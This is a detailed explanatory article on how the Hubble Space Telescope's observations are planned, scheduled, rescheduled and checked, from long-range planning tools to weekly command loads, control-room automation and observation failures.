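| Choice | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Left out | Total suitability of A to D |
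|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before E | B | A, C | D | none | 3.3 |
| Remove A | B | C, E | D | A | 2.6 |
| Remove A, then give it B's place | A | C, E | D | B | 2.7 |
| Remove C, then move D | B, D | A, E | C | none | 2.4 |

The only plan that keeps every observation has the lowest total, because C and D end up in much poorer weeks. If all the programs were high priority, a planner would probably still prefer that plan. If B were supplemental, dropping it might be better than giving two important observations poor conditions. Locking E after the planner decides stops a later search from undoing that decision.

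### Priority and disruptivity

Sponsler and Johnston tried to quantify such decisions. They proposed one measure for choosing which displaced unit to reschedule first and another for how much a new placement would disrupt the existing plan.

They called the first measure rescheduling priority and calculated it by multiplying several factors:

R = (s₁/c₁) × (s₂/c₂) × P × F × M

Here c₁ is the number of units in the displaced unit's linked group, and s₁ is how many of them are on the schedule. c₂ and s₂ are the same counts for the activities in the unit's observing program. P is 1 for a high-priority program and 0 for a supplemental one. F is 1/N, where N is the number of times SPSS has rejected the unit, but F becomes 0 once N reaches 3. M is 0 if the unit has no suitable week left because its linked partners have already run or will run too soon to move. Otherwise M is 1.

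Suppose three of the four units in a linked group and eight of the ten activities in the program are on the schedule. The program is high priority, and SPSS has rejected the remaining unit twice. That unit's rescheduling priority is 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.3.

Sponsler and Johnston defined the two ratios for partly scheduled groups and programs. The ratios favor experiments that are close to completion, since a series of observations may be worth much less with one missing. A displaced unit with no links would get a ratio of 0/1, and therefore a priority of zero, unless the software treated it as a special case. The zero priority was deliberate for displaced supplemental units, because it gave a chance to those that SPIKE had not yet scheduled.

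The factor for repeated rejections is harder to defend. Sponsler and Johnston acknowledged that SPSS might reject a unit repeatedly only because STScI had overfilled the weeks. With the 100 percent surplus that STScI later used, and equal chances for every unit, one in eight would drop to a priority of zero by bad luck alone. Hubble's schedulers now favor visits whose plan windows are about to close, which is nearly the opposite approach.

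The other measure, disruptivity, is 1 if a change leaves any unit without a week. Otherwise it is the fraction of units already on the plan that have to move. In the example, keeping all five units means moving C and D, two of the four already on the plan, so the disruptivity is 0.5. Leaving A out gives a disruptivity of 1, even though nothing else moves. The plan with the lowest disruptivity is the one that ranks last by summed suitability.

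Subtracting disruptivity from 1 gives a suitability for each week. SPIKE could combine this with the other constraints and show the result on a graph, so a planner could see which weeks would cause the least disruption.

Sponsler and Johnston tested two ways of finding such a week. Both methods left everything before a cutoff date unchanged. Sponsler and Johnston suggested a cutoff about a month ahead, because planners would not routinely want to change the following week's schedule. Both methods also barred the displaced unit from its old week and kept the later commitments but allowed them to move. The faster method then ran SPIKE's neural network once. The exhaustive method forced the unit into each later week in turn, ran the network each time, and chose the week with the lowest disruptivity.

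The test ran each method 50 times on a problem with 60 weeks and 30 units in linked groups of three. Mean disruptivity was 0.139 for the faster method and 0.038 for the exhaustive one. Sponsler and Johnston called the improvement marginal given the extra computation, which seems to understate a reduction of almost three quarters. The true size of the reduction is uncertain, however, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.197 and every trial used the same problem.

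They expected the faster method to do well when a week close to the old one was available, but to return any permitted arrangement when none was, regardless of how many units had to move. Planners most need help in those latter cases, so an average over all cases may understate the value of the exhaustive search.

In late 1991, Johnston described this work as a limited study that needed much more research, and he did not report that planners were using either measure. STScI rebuilt its planning systems so extensively that by 2002, according to Taylor and colleagues, they bore little resemblance to the ones in use at launch. Planners may therefore no longer have the controls Johnston described.

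### Daily maintenance

Planners were still adjusting the plan in 2019, when the long-range planning group had three members, one of whom described their work (Adler, in *Science Planning and Scheduling in the Multi-Mission Era*). The plan typically covered about 18 months and contained 2,000 to 2,500 visits of one to five orbits each. Each planner had roughly 700 to 800 visits, far too many to reconsider every day. The nightly run carried most plan windows forward unchanged, and the planners adjusted the plan where something had happened.

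As soon as possible, the planners rescheduled visits that had failed on the telescope and added newly approved programs, including those to which the director of STScI had awarded time during the cycle. Targets of opportunity could interrupt the schedule that Hubble was already carrying out. If a fault stopped observations, the group decided which observations to make first when the telescope resumed work.

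Building a new cycle's plan takes longer. Reid reported in 2025 that planners typically need at least ten weeks from the date STScI notifies the successful astronomers. They first find possible windows for individual observations, then combine the windows and revise the result several times. By 2025 the group had seven members, who supported Webb and the future Roman telescope as well as Hubble.

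Most of Hubble's observations need no particular date or roll angle, but Adler wrote that the share of highly constrained observing time had grown in recent years. Astronomers increasingly wanted to observe a planet passing in front of its star, or Jupiter while the Juno spacecraft flew close to it. Plan windows can be as short as half a day, according to STScI's *How Is HST Scheduled?*, and two short windows can easily conflict.

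Two astronomers might need Hubble at the same time on the afternoon of June 3, one for a planet's transit and the other for a Juno flyby. If the planet passes in front of its star every four days, the planner can try to move the transit observation to June 7. If neither event will happen again soon, the planner has to give up one observation. SPIKE can show that the two observations conflict, but it has no measure of which would contribute more to astronomy.

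Adler's group tried to sort out such conflicts in advance and consulted the Hubble Mission Office about priorities when necessary. Adler did not report how often the group consulted the office or how the office made its decisions.

### The 2009 planning change

In 2009, just after Hubble's last servicing mission, planners also changed how they built the plan to make better use of observations that could run on orbits crossing the South Atlantic Anomaly. Adler reported that this let Hubble complete three or four more science orbits each week, or up to 200 a year, and that the gain had lasted for a decade.

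Observations whose targets are behind the Earth during the Anomaly crossing suit these orbits well. If schedulers use up such observations on orbits that avoid the Anomaly, they may have nothing suitable left for those that cross it. Adler did not describe the new procedure in detail, but saving these observations for orbits where few others fit would produce this kind of gain.

The increase is about 4 or 5 percent of the roughly 84 orbits a week that Hubble later scheduled with three gyroscopes. Astronauts had also just installed new instruments, which changed the mix of observations, and Adler did not explain how the group separated the two effects. The estimate is plausible, but it comes from one of the planners who made the change.

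### Conflicts between large programs in Cycle 12

Planners faced a much harder problem in Cycle 12, which covered 2003 and 2004. STScI had started encouraging very large programs in Cycle 11. The abstract of *Resolving inherent planning and scheduling conflicts in HST's cycle 12* (Taylor, Jordan and colleagues, 2004) describes a significant shift toward programs that spent 100 orbits or more on a single area of sky. This shift caused relatively little trouble in Cycle 11, but in Cycle 12 STScI accepted several large programs whose targets were identical or close together.

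Such programs compete for the same dates as well as for total observing time, because neighboring targets come into view in the same weeks and have similar best roll angles on a given date. Suppose two programs each need 120 orbits on the same field within the same 20 days. Together they require 12 orbits a day, which is about the daily average Hubble schedules for all its users in a good week. Both programs could fit easily into a year's total, but scheduling them in those 20 days would push out nearly everything else.

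The large programs took up a substantial part of Cycle 12. According to STScI's *General Observer (GO) Proposals*, the institute accepted eight Large programs, with 440 orbits of primary observations, and two Treasury programs, which are for data of lasting value, with another 464. The total of 904 was about 30 percent of the roughly 3,000 orbits expected to be available in the following cycle.

Steven Beckwith, the director of STScI, also used 412 orbits of his discretionary time for the Hubble Ultra Deep Field, a single small field within an area that another large survey, GOODS, had already observed. *The Hubble Ultra Deep Field* (Beckwith, Somerville and Stiavelli, 2003) announced that Hubble would observe it during two periods of 40 days, beginning in September and December 2003. That is about five orbits a day, or a third of Hubble's orbits during those periods. The Ultra Deep Field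 shows how much of the schedule one field could occupy, though it may not have been one of the programs that conflicted, which the abstract on Cycle 12 does not name.

Planners had usually fit individual programs into the plan without much difficulty, but in Cycle 12, Taylor and colleagues found that their established procedures were inadequate and they had to change their tools and techniques quickly. Fitting the programs together required compromises on a larger scale than ever before. STScI's staff had to communicate closely with one another and with the affected astronomers, and some major programs needed large changes before a workable plan was possible.

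SPIKE can look for the best arrangement that the astronomers' requirements allow, but Taylor and colleagues concluded that a viable plan required changing the programs themselves. Only the astronomers could judge whether a survey would still work if Hubble took its images at a different angle or over a longer period. The abstract does not report how many programs changed or how much observing time was involved.

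STScI responded by trying to find such conflicts earlier. In *New and Important Features of Cycle 13*, part of its call for proposals, STScI acknowledged that some large programs in the previous two cycles had caused substantial difficulties for the long-range plan. Astronomers proposing large programs now had to describe when Hubble could make their observations and how flexible their requirements were.

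STScI's *Using APT for Large and Treasury Programs in Phase I* required astronomers to include in their proposals the number of orbits they wanted divided by the number of days on which Hubble could make the observations. A program requesting 120 orbits in 20 days, for example, would need six orbits a day, which shows how much of the schedule it would take. The guide also asked astronomers to assume about six minutes less viewing time in each orbit than the usual handbook gave, because shorter exposures fit into more orbits.

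Some restrictions were easy to relax. An astronomer photographing a large area as a mosaic might have specified a roll angle only to make the images line up. Turning the whole pattern by 90, 180 or 270 degrees might work just as well and make other dates possible. An astronomer who needed a spectrograph's slit to lie along a galaxy's axis had much less choice of angle.

By the time Hubble was operating with two gyroscopes, STScI had added a direct check. According to its *Large and Treasury Program Proposals*, staff would contact everyone proposing a large program within two weeks of the deadline to make sure they understood the program's scheduling constraints. In Cycle 13, the selection meeting was about two months after the deadline. On a similar timetable, staff could identify conflicts before the reviewers chose the programs, instead of negotiating changes afterwards. STScI's instructions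 do not include figures on whether this reduced conflicts.

### Requests for an earlier date

Astronomers whose observations are a long way off often ask planners to schedule them sooner. STScI refuses most of these requests. Its *Proposal Scheduling* states that the institute schedules programs to make the telescope as efficient as possible, and will not consider advancing or postponing one for any other reason, except possibly a compelling scientific argument, so a student's approaching thesis deadline would probably not be enough.

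Reid explained the policy using the plan for Webb, where some observations from one cycle extend well into the next. Moving one of them to an earlier date displaces observations that are already scheduled and makes the whole schedule less efficient, so the benefit to the astronomer who requested the move is smaller than the loss to everyone else.

In the example with unit E, making room in week 2 displaced C, which displaced D, and both ended up in worse weeks. That may be acceptable if E can run only in week 2. If E could run equally well later, the other astronomers would get worse observing conditions just so that one astronomer could have data sooner.

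Filling a gap with an observation planned for later has little effect on other users and uses time that might otherwise be wasted. An astronomer can therefore improve the chances of an early date by loosening the program's constraints.

STScI also generally does not let astronomers add constraints after it has accepted a program, unless they could not have foreseen the need when they applied. Without this rule, an astronomer could win time with a flexible proposal and then ask for the most convenient dates.

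### MUSE

Choosing between programs is difficult partly because a single score doesn't show what each would give up. Johnston, who had moved to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked with Giuliano on software to keep competing goals separate and let several people weigh them together. They called it the Multi-User Scheduling Environment, or MUSE, and adapted it to the James Webb Space Telescope, which was then under construction.

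According to *MUSE* (Johnston and Giuliano, 2009), the Webb version tried to minimize gaps in the schedule and the number of observations that missed their last opportunity of the year. It also tried to limit the angular momentum that builds up in the telescope's reaction wheels as sunlight presses on its sunshade. Webb has to fire thrusters to remove this momentum, and the fuel they use can limit how long the mission lasts. There is no obvious way to weigh an hour of wasted time against a kilogram of fuel, so combining the three goals into one score would require an invented weighting.

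MUSE instead generated many schedules. An evolutionary algorithm proposed sets of scheduling choices and sent them to SPIKE, which worked out the resulting schedules and returned a separate value for each goal. The algorithm used these values to select the better candidates, varied them to produce the next set, and repeated the process.

The aim was to find Pareto-optimal schedules, which cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Suppose schedule P has 40 hours of gaps and five missed observations, Q has 30 hours and nine, and R has 45 hours and nine. If all three have the same momentum, there is no reason to choose R, because P is better on both of the other goals. Choosing between P and Q requires a judgment about how many hours of telescope time a missed observation is worth.

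Each participant could set limits on the values they would accept and see the others' limits. If one person would accept up to 42 hours of gaps and another up to six missed observations, only schedule P would satisfy both. If the second person would accept no more than four missed observations, none of the three schedules would satisfy both, and someone would have to compromise. Participants did not need to be online at the same time. With MUSE, they had to agree on a schedule themselves or, if they could not, find someone to decide for them.

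This approach would have made some trade-offs in Hubble's plan easier to see, but a case like Cycle 12 would still have required negotiation. MUSE chose among schedules that the software could build from existing requirements, and in Cycle 12 the planners had to change those requirements.

There is no good evidence that MUSE reached operational use. In 2009, Johnston and Giuliano wrote that their versions for Webb and for the Cassini mission to Saturn were "by no means complete", although both missions' operations teams had shown interest. The abstract of their 2011 paper, *Multi-Objective Scheduling for Space Science Missions*, still described MUSE as an architecture for connecting new algorithms to existing scheduling software. Reid's 2025 account of planning for Hubble and Webb does not mention MUSE, but this is weak evidence because it does not name SPIKE either.

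## Building, checking and rebuilding the weekly schedule

Hubble's weekly schedules start at 0:00 Universal Time on Monday, which is Sunday evening in Baltimore. The long-range plan determines which visits may run that week. A calendar builder then decides which of them will run, in what order and at what minute. Staff turn the finished calendar into commands.

### The timetable for one week

Strolger, Rest and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations for optimizing rapid ultraviolet HST observations of gravitational wave optical counterparts*, set out the timetable for astronomers who need observations at short notice. For a schedule starting on Monday, March 16, 2020, it gives these dates:

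| Date | Days before the start | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, March 4 | 12 | STScI compiles the pool of visits from the long-range plan |
| Thursday and Friday, March 5–6 | 11–10 | The calendar builder assembles the calendar in SPSS, and other software produces a first version of the Science Mission Specification (SMS) |
| Monday, March 9 | 7 | STScI requests contacts with relay satellites and adds them to the schedule |
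| Tuesday to Thursday, March 10–12 | 6–4 | Software merges the spacecraft's own commands with the SMS and generates the command loads |
| Thursday and Friday, March 12–13 | 4–3 | Goddard verifies the command loads and prepares them for transmission |
| Sunday evening, March 15 | 1 | Hubble starts the schedule |

In interviews STScI published in 2022, the planner Brigette Hesman explained that her group gives the schedulers a list of priorities along with the pool. The planners point out visits that have to run at particular times, are unusually long or produce a lot of data. They also try to resolve conflicts beforehand so that the schedulers don't have to keep reworking the week's schedule.

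The calendar can still change after the builder has finished it. Hubble has two opportunities per orbit to use a relay satellite, or about 210 a week, and typically uses 100 to 120 of them. STScI requests these contacts only after building the calendar, and adding them may require changes to the calendar a week before Hubble is due to start it.

Accounts differ on how far ahead work on each schedule begins. In 1998, Giuliano wrote that STScI created each schedule three weeks before Hubble carried it out. An undated STScI guide also gives three weeks, with the command loads sent to Goddard about five days before the start. By 2020 the lead time was 12 days. In 2025, Reid put the start of work on a Thursday, ten days before the first observation, which matches the 2020 timetable except that it leaves out Wednesday's work on the pool. STScI therefore seems to have shortened the process by more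 than a week since 1998, although the accounts may not all start from the same step.

### Putting visits in order

The calendar includes the start and end of every turn, each guide star acquisition, small pointing movements and the exposures. A week has about 105 orbits. When Hubble was operating with three gyroscopes, calendar builders typically filled 80 to 84 of them with visits from regular programs and added 10 to 15 snapshots, short observations that can fit into part of an orbit.

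Builders have little choice about when to schedule observations tied to an exact time. Among the rest, they favor visits whose plan windows are about to close, especially those left over from earlier cycles. They can also bring visits forward from later weeks, and they use snapshots to fill the remaining time.

The order of two visits can matter even when both can run at any time that week. Suppose targets P and Q lie in the plane of Hubble's orbit, 90° apart. Each is in view for 51 minutes of every 95-minute orbit, and each visit needs one full viewing period. P is in view from minute 0 to minute 51 and returns at minute 95. Q is in view from minute 24 to minute 75 and returns at minute 119.

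Hubble takes 15 minutes to turn from one target to the other. If the builder puts Q first, the telescope finishes at minute 75, reaches P's position at minute 90 and waits five minutes for P to appear, so the gap between the two viewing periods is 20 minutes. If P goes first, the telescope finishes at minute 51 and reaches Q at minute 66. Q disappears nine minutes later, before the telescope can find its guide stars, so the visit has to wait until minute 119 and the gap grows to 68 minutes.

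If P's astronomer needs an exposure at exactly minute 30, P has to go first. The builder can then look for a snapshot to put in the gap. Suppose one has a target that is 135° from both P and Q and in view from minute 59 to minute 110. The turns there and back take about 45 minutes, leaving 23 minutes on the target. Finding guide stars takes about 13 of those, so the snapshot gets ten minutes of exposure. But if Hubble is crossing the South Atlantic Anomaly at the time, the snapshot is impossible too, and the builder may do better to move P and Q to another day and leave this stretch to other visits.

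A real week has dozens of these choices, and each one affects the next. In 2025, STScI's short-term scheduling group had nine members, who built the schedules for both Hubble and Webb. Ryan Logue, one of the schedulers STScI interviewed in 2022, alternated between three weeks on Hubble and three on Webb.

### Problems that appear only in the detailed schedule

SPIKE can't find the 68-minute gap, because it doesn't put the visits within a week in order. Other problems depend on which visits are next to each other too. Before launch, Muscettola and Smith pointed out that Hubble could warm up one instrument while turning, but only if it had enough power to do both.

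Data storage can cause a similar problem. A week may have ample capacity in total, but two visits that each produce a lot of data can fill the onboard recorder if they run back to back with no relay contact between them. The builder can put a smaller visit between them, or STScI can request another contact.

SPIKE receives only the results of these decisions, including the list of visits that SPSS left out. Sponsler and Johnston noted that such feedback can invalidate SPIKE's earlier scheduling decisions. A visit can be left out just because the week is full, so being on the list is weak evidence of a mistake in the visit's program.

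SPSS also missed problems. In *Investigations into Generalization of Constraint-Based Scheduling Theories with Applications to Space Telescope*, Muscettola and Smith (1996) reported that it did not adequately represent many detailed physical constraints, so people had to do a significant amount of checking by hand before Hubble could carry out a schedule. Muscettola and Smith do not list the missing constraints or count the violations that people found.

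### HSTS

Muscettola and Smith wanted to automate much more of this work. At Carnegie Mellon University, they developed the Heuristic Scheduling Testbed System (HSTS), which worked out the order of Hubble's observations and the detailed steps needed to carry them out.

HSTS represents the telescope as a set of components, each in exactly one state at any time. The pointing system, for example, may be turning, locking onto a target, locked on it or unlocked. Rules connect the states. A camera can expose only while the pointing system is locked on the right target, and the pointing system can be locked on a target only while that target is in view.

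As Muscettola (1993), in *HSTS*, described it, the program scheduled observations in a repeating cycle:

1. It chose the next observation using a simplified model, with estimates of how long the telescope would need to prepare.
2. It placed the observation on a detailed timeline and looked for rules that the timeline did not yet satisfy.
3. It added whatever those rules required, such as a turn, an instrument warm-up or a transfer of data to the ground, and repeated this until every rule was satisfied.
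4. It used the actual preparation time to correct the simplified model, then chose another observation.

HSTS also left start times flexible where possible. If an exposure could begin at any time between 2:10 and 2:25, HSTS kept the whole range, so a small delay elsewhere did not necessarily mean rebuilding the schedule.

In the largest test, HSTS scheduled 50 observations for which astronomers had set no timing conditions. It took 2 hours 34 minutes to produce a schedule covering almost 53 hours. At that rate, a full week's schedule would have taken about eight hours, which was fast enough to be useful. But the test covered only two of Hubble's six instruments and did not model the limits on electric power.

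*Balancing Antagonistic Time and Resource Utilization Constraints in Over-Subscribed Scheduling Problems* (Smith and Pathak, 1991) describes a separate experiment on the order of observations. The researchers created six random problems, each with 30 observations, of which between 10 and 20 had to run within a particular period. Switching between instruments could take more than three hours, so grouping observations that used the same instrument saved a lot of time.

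One rule chose the observation that could start soonest, unless this would make others impossible. Another first placed the observation with the fewest possible start times. A combined method began with the most restricted observations and switched to the soonest-start rule once the remaining observations had similar numbers of possible start times. The average results were:

| Method | Time-limited observations scheduled | Share of time spent observing | Preparations longer than an hour |
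|---|---|---|---|
| Soonest start | 72% | 21.6% | 4.3 |
| Most restricted first | 93% | 17.2% | 8.2 |
| Combined | 93% | 20.5% | 7.2 |

The combined method scheduled as many time-limited observations as the second rule did, and gained about 1.2 hours of observing in the 36-hour test period.

The comparison is relevant to Hubble because STScI's algorithm resembled the second rule. Muscettola and Smith called the two "quite close" in *Decomposability and Scalability in Space-Based Observatory Scheduling*. But Smith and Pathak had not seen STScI's code and relied on sparse documentation. As they understood it, STScI gave each observation a fixed score that included its priority, whereas their rule ignored priority and recalculated how restricted each observation was as the schedule filled up. STScI's algorithm also compared several observations at each step.

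Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *HSTS Space Observatory Scheduler* accurately describes the result as an improvement over a variant of the operational algorithm. The experiment did not include the astronomers who guided SPSS by hand, so it provides no evidence that HSTS would have built better calendars than they did. It also treated each preparation as a delay of known length, whereas HSTS's full model worked out the individual steps. Muscettola and Smith called the results demonstrative and did not propose the combined method as a final solution.

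The Carnegie Mellon researchers criticized SPSS but did not object to SPIKE's division of the year into weeks. Muscettola and Smith described each week as a smaller, more tractable problem, and they designed HSTS to solve such problems. The strongest criticism of fixed weeks came from Giuliano at STScI. HSTS might have made better use of a week with a poor mix of observations, but it could not have added suitable observations that SPIKE had assigned to another week.

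HSTS did not replace SPSS, which STScI was still using to build calendars in 2020. The Carnegie Mellon team later developed a version of HSTS for a smaller NASA observatory, the Submillimeter Wave Astronomy Satellite.

### Verification at Goddard

Goddard's staff do the last check of the command loads before transmission. Under the 2020 timetable, they have Thursday and Friday to do it, because both STScI and Goddard normally support Hubble only during working hours on weekdays.

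Strolger and colleagues call this check "final command load verification", and STScI's undated guide calls it final checking and verification. Neither lists the tests, explains what would make Goddard reject a load or gives an example of an error caught at this stage, though Goddard may well have caught some.

Once Goddard's software has a schedule, one program uses the planned observations and relay contacts to forecast how full Hubble's recorders will get, usually for the next 4 to 11 days. It issues a warning if Hubble is likely to lose data within four days. Another checks that there are enough contacts to send every command load. Burley, Gouler and colleagues describe both programs in *Automation of Hubble Space Telescope Mission Operations* as part of a larger change in how Goddard runs the telescope.

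### Automating the control room

For more than 21 years, controllers watched Hubble around the clock. On each shift, four people operated the telescope and two looked after the computers and networks on the ground. In late 2006, budget projections implied cutting the operations staff by about half. NASA decided to automate the routine work, and on June 13, 2011 it began staffing the control room for only eight hours a day, five days a week. Automation and combining the separate operations teams reduced their staff by 75 percent.

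Automation replaced several kinds of human monitoring:

| Task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft health | Controllers watched more than 3,900 measurements and judged which alarms were harmless | Software applies engineers' rules and alerts the specialist on call |
| Guide stars | Controllers watched and recorded every acquisition | Hubble counts consecutive failures, and software alerts staff if they persist |
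| Recorders | Controllers tracked the stored data and commanded each transfer to the ground | Software forecasts data losses and commands the transfers |
| Command loads | Controllers sent about four a day | Software sends them during scheduled contacts |
| Changes to relay contacts | Controllers assessed the effects | Software draws up a new plan for the contacts |

The engineers' rules had to allow for readings that looked alarming but were normal. For example, the wheels that rotate the telescope could exceed their usual torque limit during a turn. Before the software alerted anyone, a rule could require a reading to stay outside its limit for a certain time or compare it with other measurements.

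Missing a command load was a more serious risk, because Hubble would go into safe mode. Controllers typically had about three and a half hours to send a load to the computer that runs the instruments, until engineers changed the software so that Hubble could store the load in its main computer first. This gave them about 24 hours. If a load has not reached Hubble five and a half hours before its deadline, the system alerts staff so that somebody can come in and send it.

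Before the change, the automated system ran for eight months with controllers still present day and night. The team also held a two-day simulation and introduced faults to test how people on call would respond. A year after the change, Burley and colleagues reported that about 0.1 percent of observations were missing any data, below the 1 percent limit NASA had accepted. Some of them managed the project, but the figure is specific and supports their conclusion that routine operations did not need someone at a console all night.

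These checks test for faults in the telescope, the ground system or the links between them, and may not reveal a mistake in the observation itself. If an astronomer entered the wrong star's coordinates, Hubble could still find suitable guide stars, take the exposure and return all the data without setting off an alarm.

### Rebuilding the schedule for targets of opportunity

Some observations cannot wait for the normal process. In August 2017, ground-based detectors picked up gravitational waves from the merger of two neutron stars. Such a merger can produce a kilonova, a glow that fades quickly, and the ultraviolet light from its first days is important for working out its composition. Strolger and colleagues wrote that the event surprised astronomers and exposed a lack of coordination in their response.

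STScI classes a target of opportunity as disruptive if Hubble has to observe it in less than 21 days. The threshold is this long because of the weekly timetable. A request that just misses one Wednesday's pool has to wait a week for the next one, and the schedule built from that pool starts 12 days later, so the total wait is at least 19 days.

A faster response means changing a schedule that is already in preparation. The new visit rarely takes exactly as long as one it could replace, so schedulers have to rearrange other visits to keep the telescope busy. They generally have to replace the schedule that Hubble is already carrying out if the response is needed within a week. STScI builds a new SMS, and Goddard interrupts the old one and sends the new commands. According to Reid, this often requires schedulers and instrument teams to work around the clock, so STScI limits how many such requests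 it accepts.

The new observation may also need the same time as another that cannot be moved, such as an observation of a planet passing in front of its star. STScI decides these cases individually, and its director can settle a direct conflict.

STScI asks astronomers to do much of the preparation before an event happens. They should agree with STScI on what evidence will justify a request, because an ordinary supernova can look like a kilonova at first and acting too soon can waste the observation. They should also prepare several versions of the observing program for targets of different brightness. When a promising event occurs, the astronomers should warn the Program Coordinator and set a deadline for finding a suitable target, after which they will give up. STScI and Goddard can then make sure the right staff are available.

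For these urgent programs, STScI also tells astronomers to describe the timing in a comment rather than enter strict timing links in the proposal software, because the links would not give schedulers enough information about how flexible the timing is. A comment might say, for example, that the second visit should follow the first by about 12 hours, give or take three. The timing of every later visit should be given relative to the first, so that if an intermediate visit fails, the next one still has a date. This approach loses some automatic checking, but people can adjust the schedule more quickly.

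STScI keeps some checks even when time is short. As of 2020, it did not allow astronomers to use the far-ultraviolet detectors for ultra-rapid observations, those needed within 48 hours, because the detectors require the bright-star check. Astronomers had to use other instruments for these observations.

In 2020, Strolger and colleagues expected an ultra-rapid observation to take at least 24 hours from the submission of the detailed program to the first exposure, and more likely about 36. Hubble has since been slightly faster, starting to observe AT2025ulz, a possible kilonova, just under 24 hours after astronomers triggered the request. Reid cautioned that such a fast response is possible only if the program is almost ready to run and relay contacts come at the right times.

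Neither account explains how Goddard fits its final verification into the schedule for an ultra-rapid request. The routine timetable allows parts of two working days for verifying the loads and preparing them for transmission, but an ultra-rapid request allows about one day for everything from choosing guide stars to sending the commands. Staff may do the same checks outside normal hours, or they may check only what has changed.

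## Observations that failed after passing review

Some observations still fail after these checks. Reid wrote in October 2025 that "a few percent" of Hubble and Webb observations combined can fail. STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 11* had given the same figure for Hubble alone more than 20 years earlier. At 3 percent, Hubble would lose two or three of the 83 orbits now scheduled in an average week.

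That looks low compared with the 5 to 10 percent or more that Carlberg reported for guide star trouble alone. But an observation with guide star trouble may still produce usable data, and Webb observations may fail less often than Hubble observations.

The total also includes failures with very different causes. The Cycle 11 call mentioned guide stars, instrument anomalies and safe modes, and a smaller fraction of failures with no clear cause. A mistake that everybody overlooked in the observing program counts towards the same few percent. STScI does not appear to have published a breakdown, so the best evidence of what review missed comes from individual cases, which can't show how often mistakes got through.

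### Equipment faults

On June 13, 2021, the computer that runs Hubble's instruments halted, and the instruments went into safe mode. NASA first suspected a deteriorating memory module, but the command to switch to the backup module also failed. A more careful review of that week's schedule could not have saved its observations.

Review might have prevented a failure on April 17, 1995, which STScI (1995) traced to an interaction between two instruments. The Faint Object Spectrograph was turning on its high voltage while the Goddard High Resolution Spectrograph was taking data. Engineers already knew that the high-voltage relay produced electrical noise. They believed that the unit collecting data from the instruments registered a pulse of this noise as the start of a transmission. When no data followed, the unit accepted no science data for five minutes. Two lines of data from the Goddard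 spectrograph built up in the meantime and arrived back to back, which caused the unit to shut off that instrument's connection.

To prevent this, a reviewer would have had to trace the effects of the noise from one instrument to another. STScI changed the commands to keep the first spectrograph's data connection off while its high voltage came on, so later schedules avoided the problem without anyone having to remember it.

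### Lost guide stars

NASA's daily reports on Hubble count how often the telescope found its guide stars, both at first and when it had to find them again during a visit. The news site SpaceRef republished many of them. These four cover a few days each:

| Period | Successful acquisitions | Successful reacquisitions | Guide star anomalies listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2004 | 38 of 38 | 35 of 35 | 1 |
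| September 4–8, 2009 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 29 | 0 |
| February 12–16, 2010 | 27 of 30 | 34 of 36 | 3 |
| Late July 2010 | 22 of 22 | 20 of 21 | 1 |

Four short periods are too few to establish a failure rate, and the counts need interpretation. According to SpaceRef's *NASA Hubble Space Telescope Daily Report # 3623*, all 38 acquisitions in the 2004 period succeeded, but in one, a guidance sensor failed to lock and Hubble had to rely on the other sensor. SpaceRef's *NASA Hubble Space Telescope Daily Report #4925* (2009) lists no anomalies.

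The five failures in SpaceRef's *NASA Hubble Space Telescope Status Update #5033* (2010) came from three incidents, because one failed acquisition led to two failed reacquisitions. Each time, Hubble fell back on its gyroscopes. The failures affected a survey of young stars in Orion twice in two days. The report also lists detector calibrations among the affected exposures, including some that measured the signal a detector produces in the dark. Those measurements don't need accurate pointing, so the list probably overstates what astronomers lost. The July failure that SpaceRef recorded affected only calibrations.

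Some guide star failures may have had a cause that existed before the schedule reached the telescope. STScI's *Monthly Observatory Report* (1994) for August recorded one failure in 447 acquisitions and reacquisitions, plus 19 in which Hubble had to use a less precise guiding mode. Eleven of those 19 involved the same pair of stars. In April 1995, seven of the 11 failures to find a guide star occurred on one day, all with the same pair.

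Such clusters suggest a problem with the guide stars themselves, perhaps a wrong catalog position or an unrecognized double star. With one reacquisition per orbit, a bad pair could cause seven failures in about 11 hours. A better catalog might prevent this, but a planner or calendar builder cannot see the problem in the schedule. Once a pair has failed, staff can avoid using it again.

### Errors in programs and commands

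Wrong target coordinates are STScI's standard example of an astronomer's error. Even correct coordinates can go out of date. A star that moves one arcsecond a year across the sky shifts 26 arcseconds between 2000 and 2026, far enough to fall outside a spectrograph's opening. The astronomer must therefore supply the star's motion and the date to which its coordinates apply.

The August 1994 report describes a similar mistake in a calibration program for the Goddard High Resolution Spectrograph. Each exposure was supposed to use a lamp inside the instrument, but the program specified the large opening for starlight instead. This time the lamp did not turn on, which triggered an error message that revealed the problem. STScI attributed the failure to the proposal and found nothing wrong with the hardware. Software could probably have caught the mistake beforehand by checking that every internal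 calibration exposure named a lamp.

In the same month, the Faint Object Camera observed the star cluster NGC 6397 at the wrong roll angle. STScI blamed "a scheduling problem" without explaining further, so the error could have arisen in SPIKE, in SPSS or in a manual change. Of the 1994 failures, this one is the most clearly due to scheduling. If the program specified the required angle, software or a person should have been able to catch the error by comparing that angle with the one in the finished schedule.

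Commands could also be wrong even when the program and schedule were correct. Hubble's motion around the Earth shifts the lines in a spectrum back and forth, and the size of the shift depends on the target's direction. STScI's *Monthly Observatory Report* for June 1994 stated that, for moving targets such as planets, the commands for the Goddard High Resolution Spectrograph set both sky coordinates to zero. The instrument therefore corrected for the wrong shift.

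Reading the astronomer's program would not have revealed this fault. A check for impossible coordinates would also have missed it, because zero is valid for both coordinates. Someone had to compare the commands with the target's real position, or notice the error in the data. STScI corrected the commands from the schedule for July 11, 1994.

### The shutter failure of August 1994

The best-documented case is a calibration that went wrong on August 3, 1994. It was meant to measure how each of the two shutter blades in Hubble's main camera, the second Wide Field and Planetary Camera, reflected light from an internal lamp. This required new commands to put the chosen blade in position before each exposure. STScI identified two independent mistakes in its detailed account.

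The new commands moved the shutter while the camera was still reading out the previous exposure. A written operating restriction prohibited this because it could cause data loss. The movement made the camera delay its next readout by a minute, but the schedule allowed only 62 seconds for that readout. After about two seconds of data, the computer that ran the instruments commanded the transfer to stop. The data-collecting unit then shut off the camera's connection and never received the data from the remaining exposures in the set.

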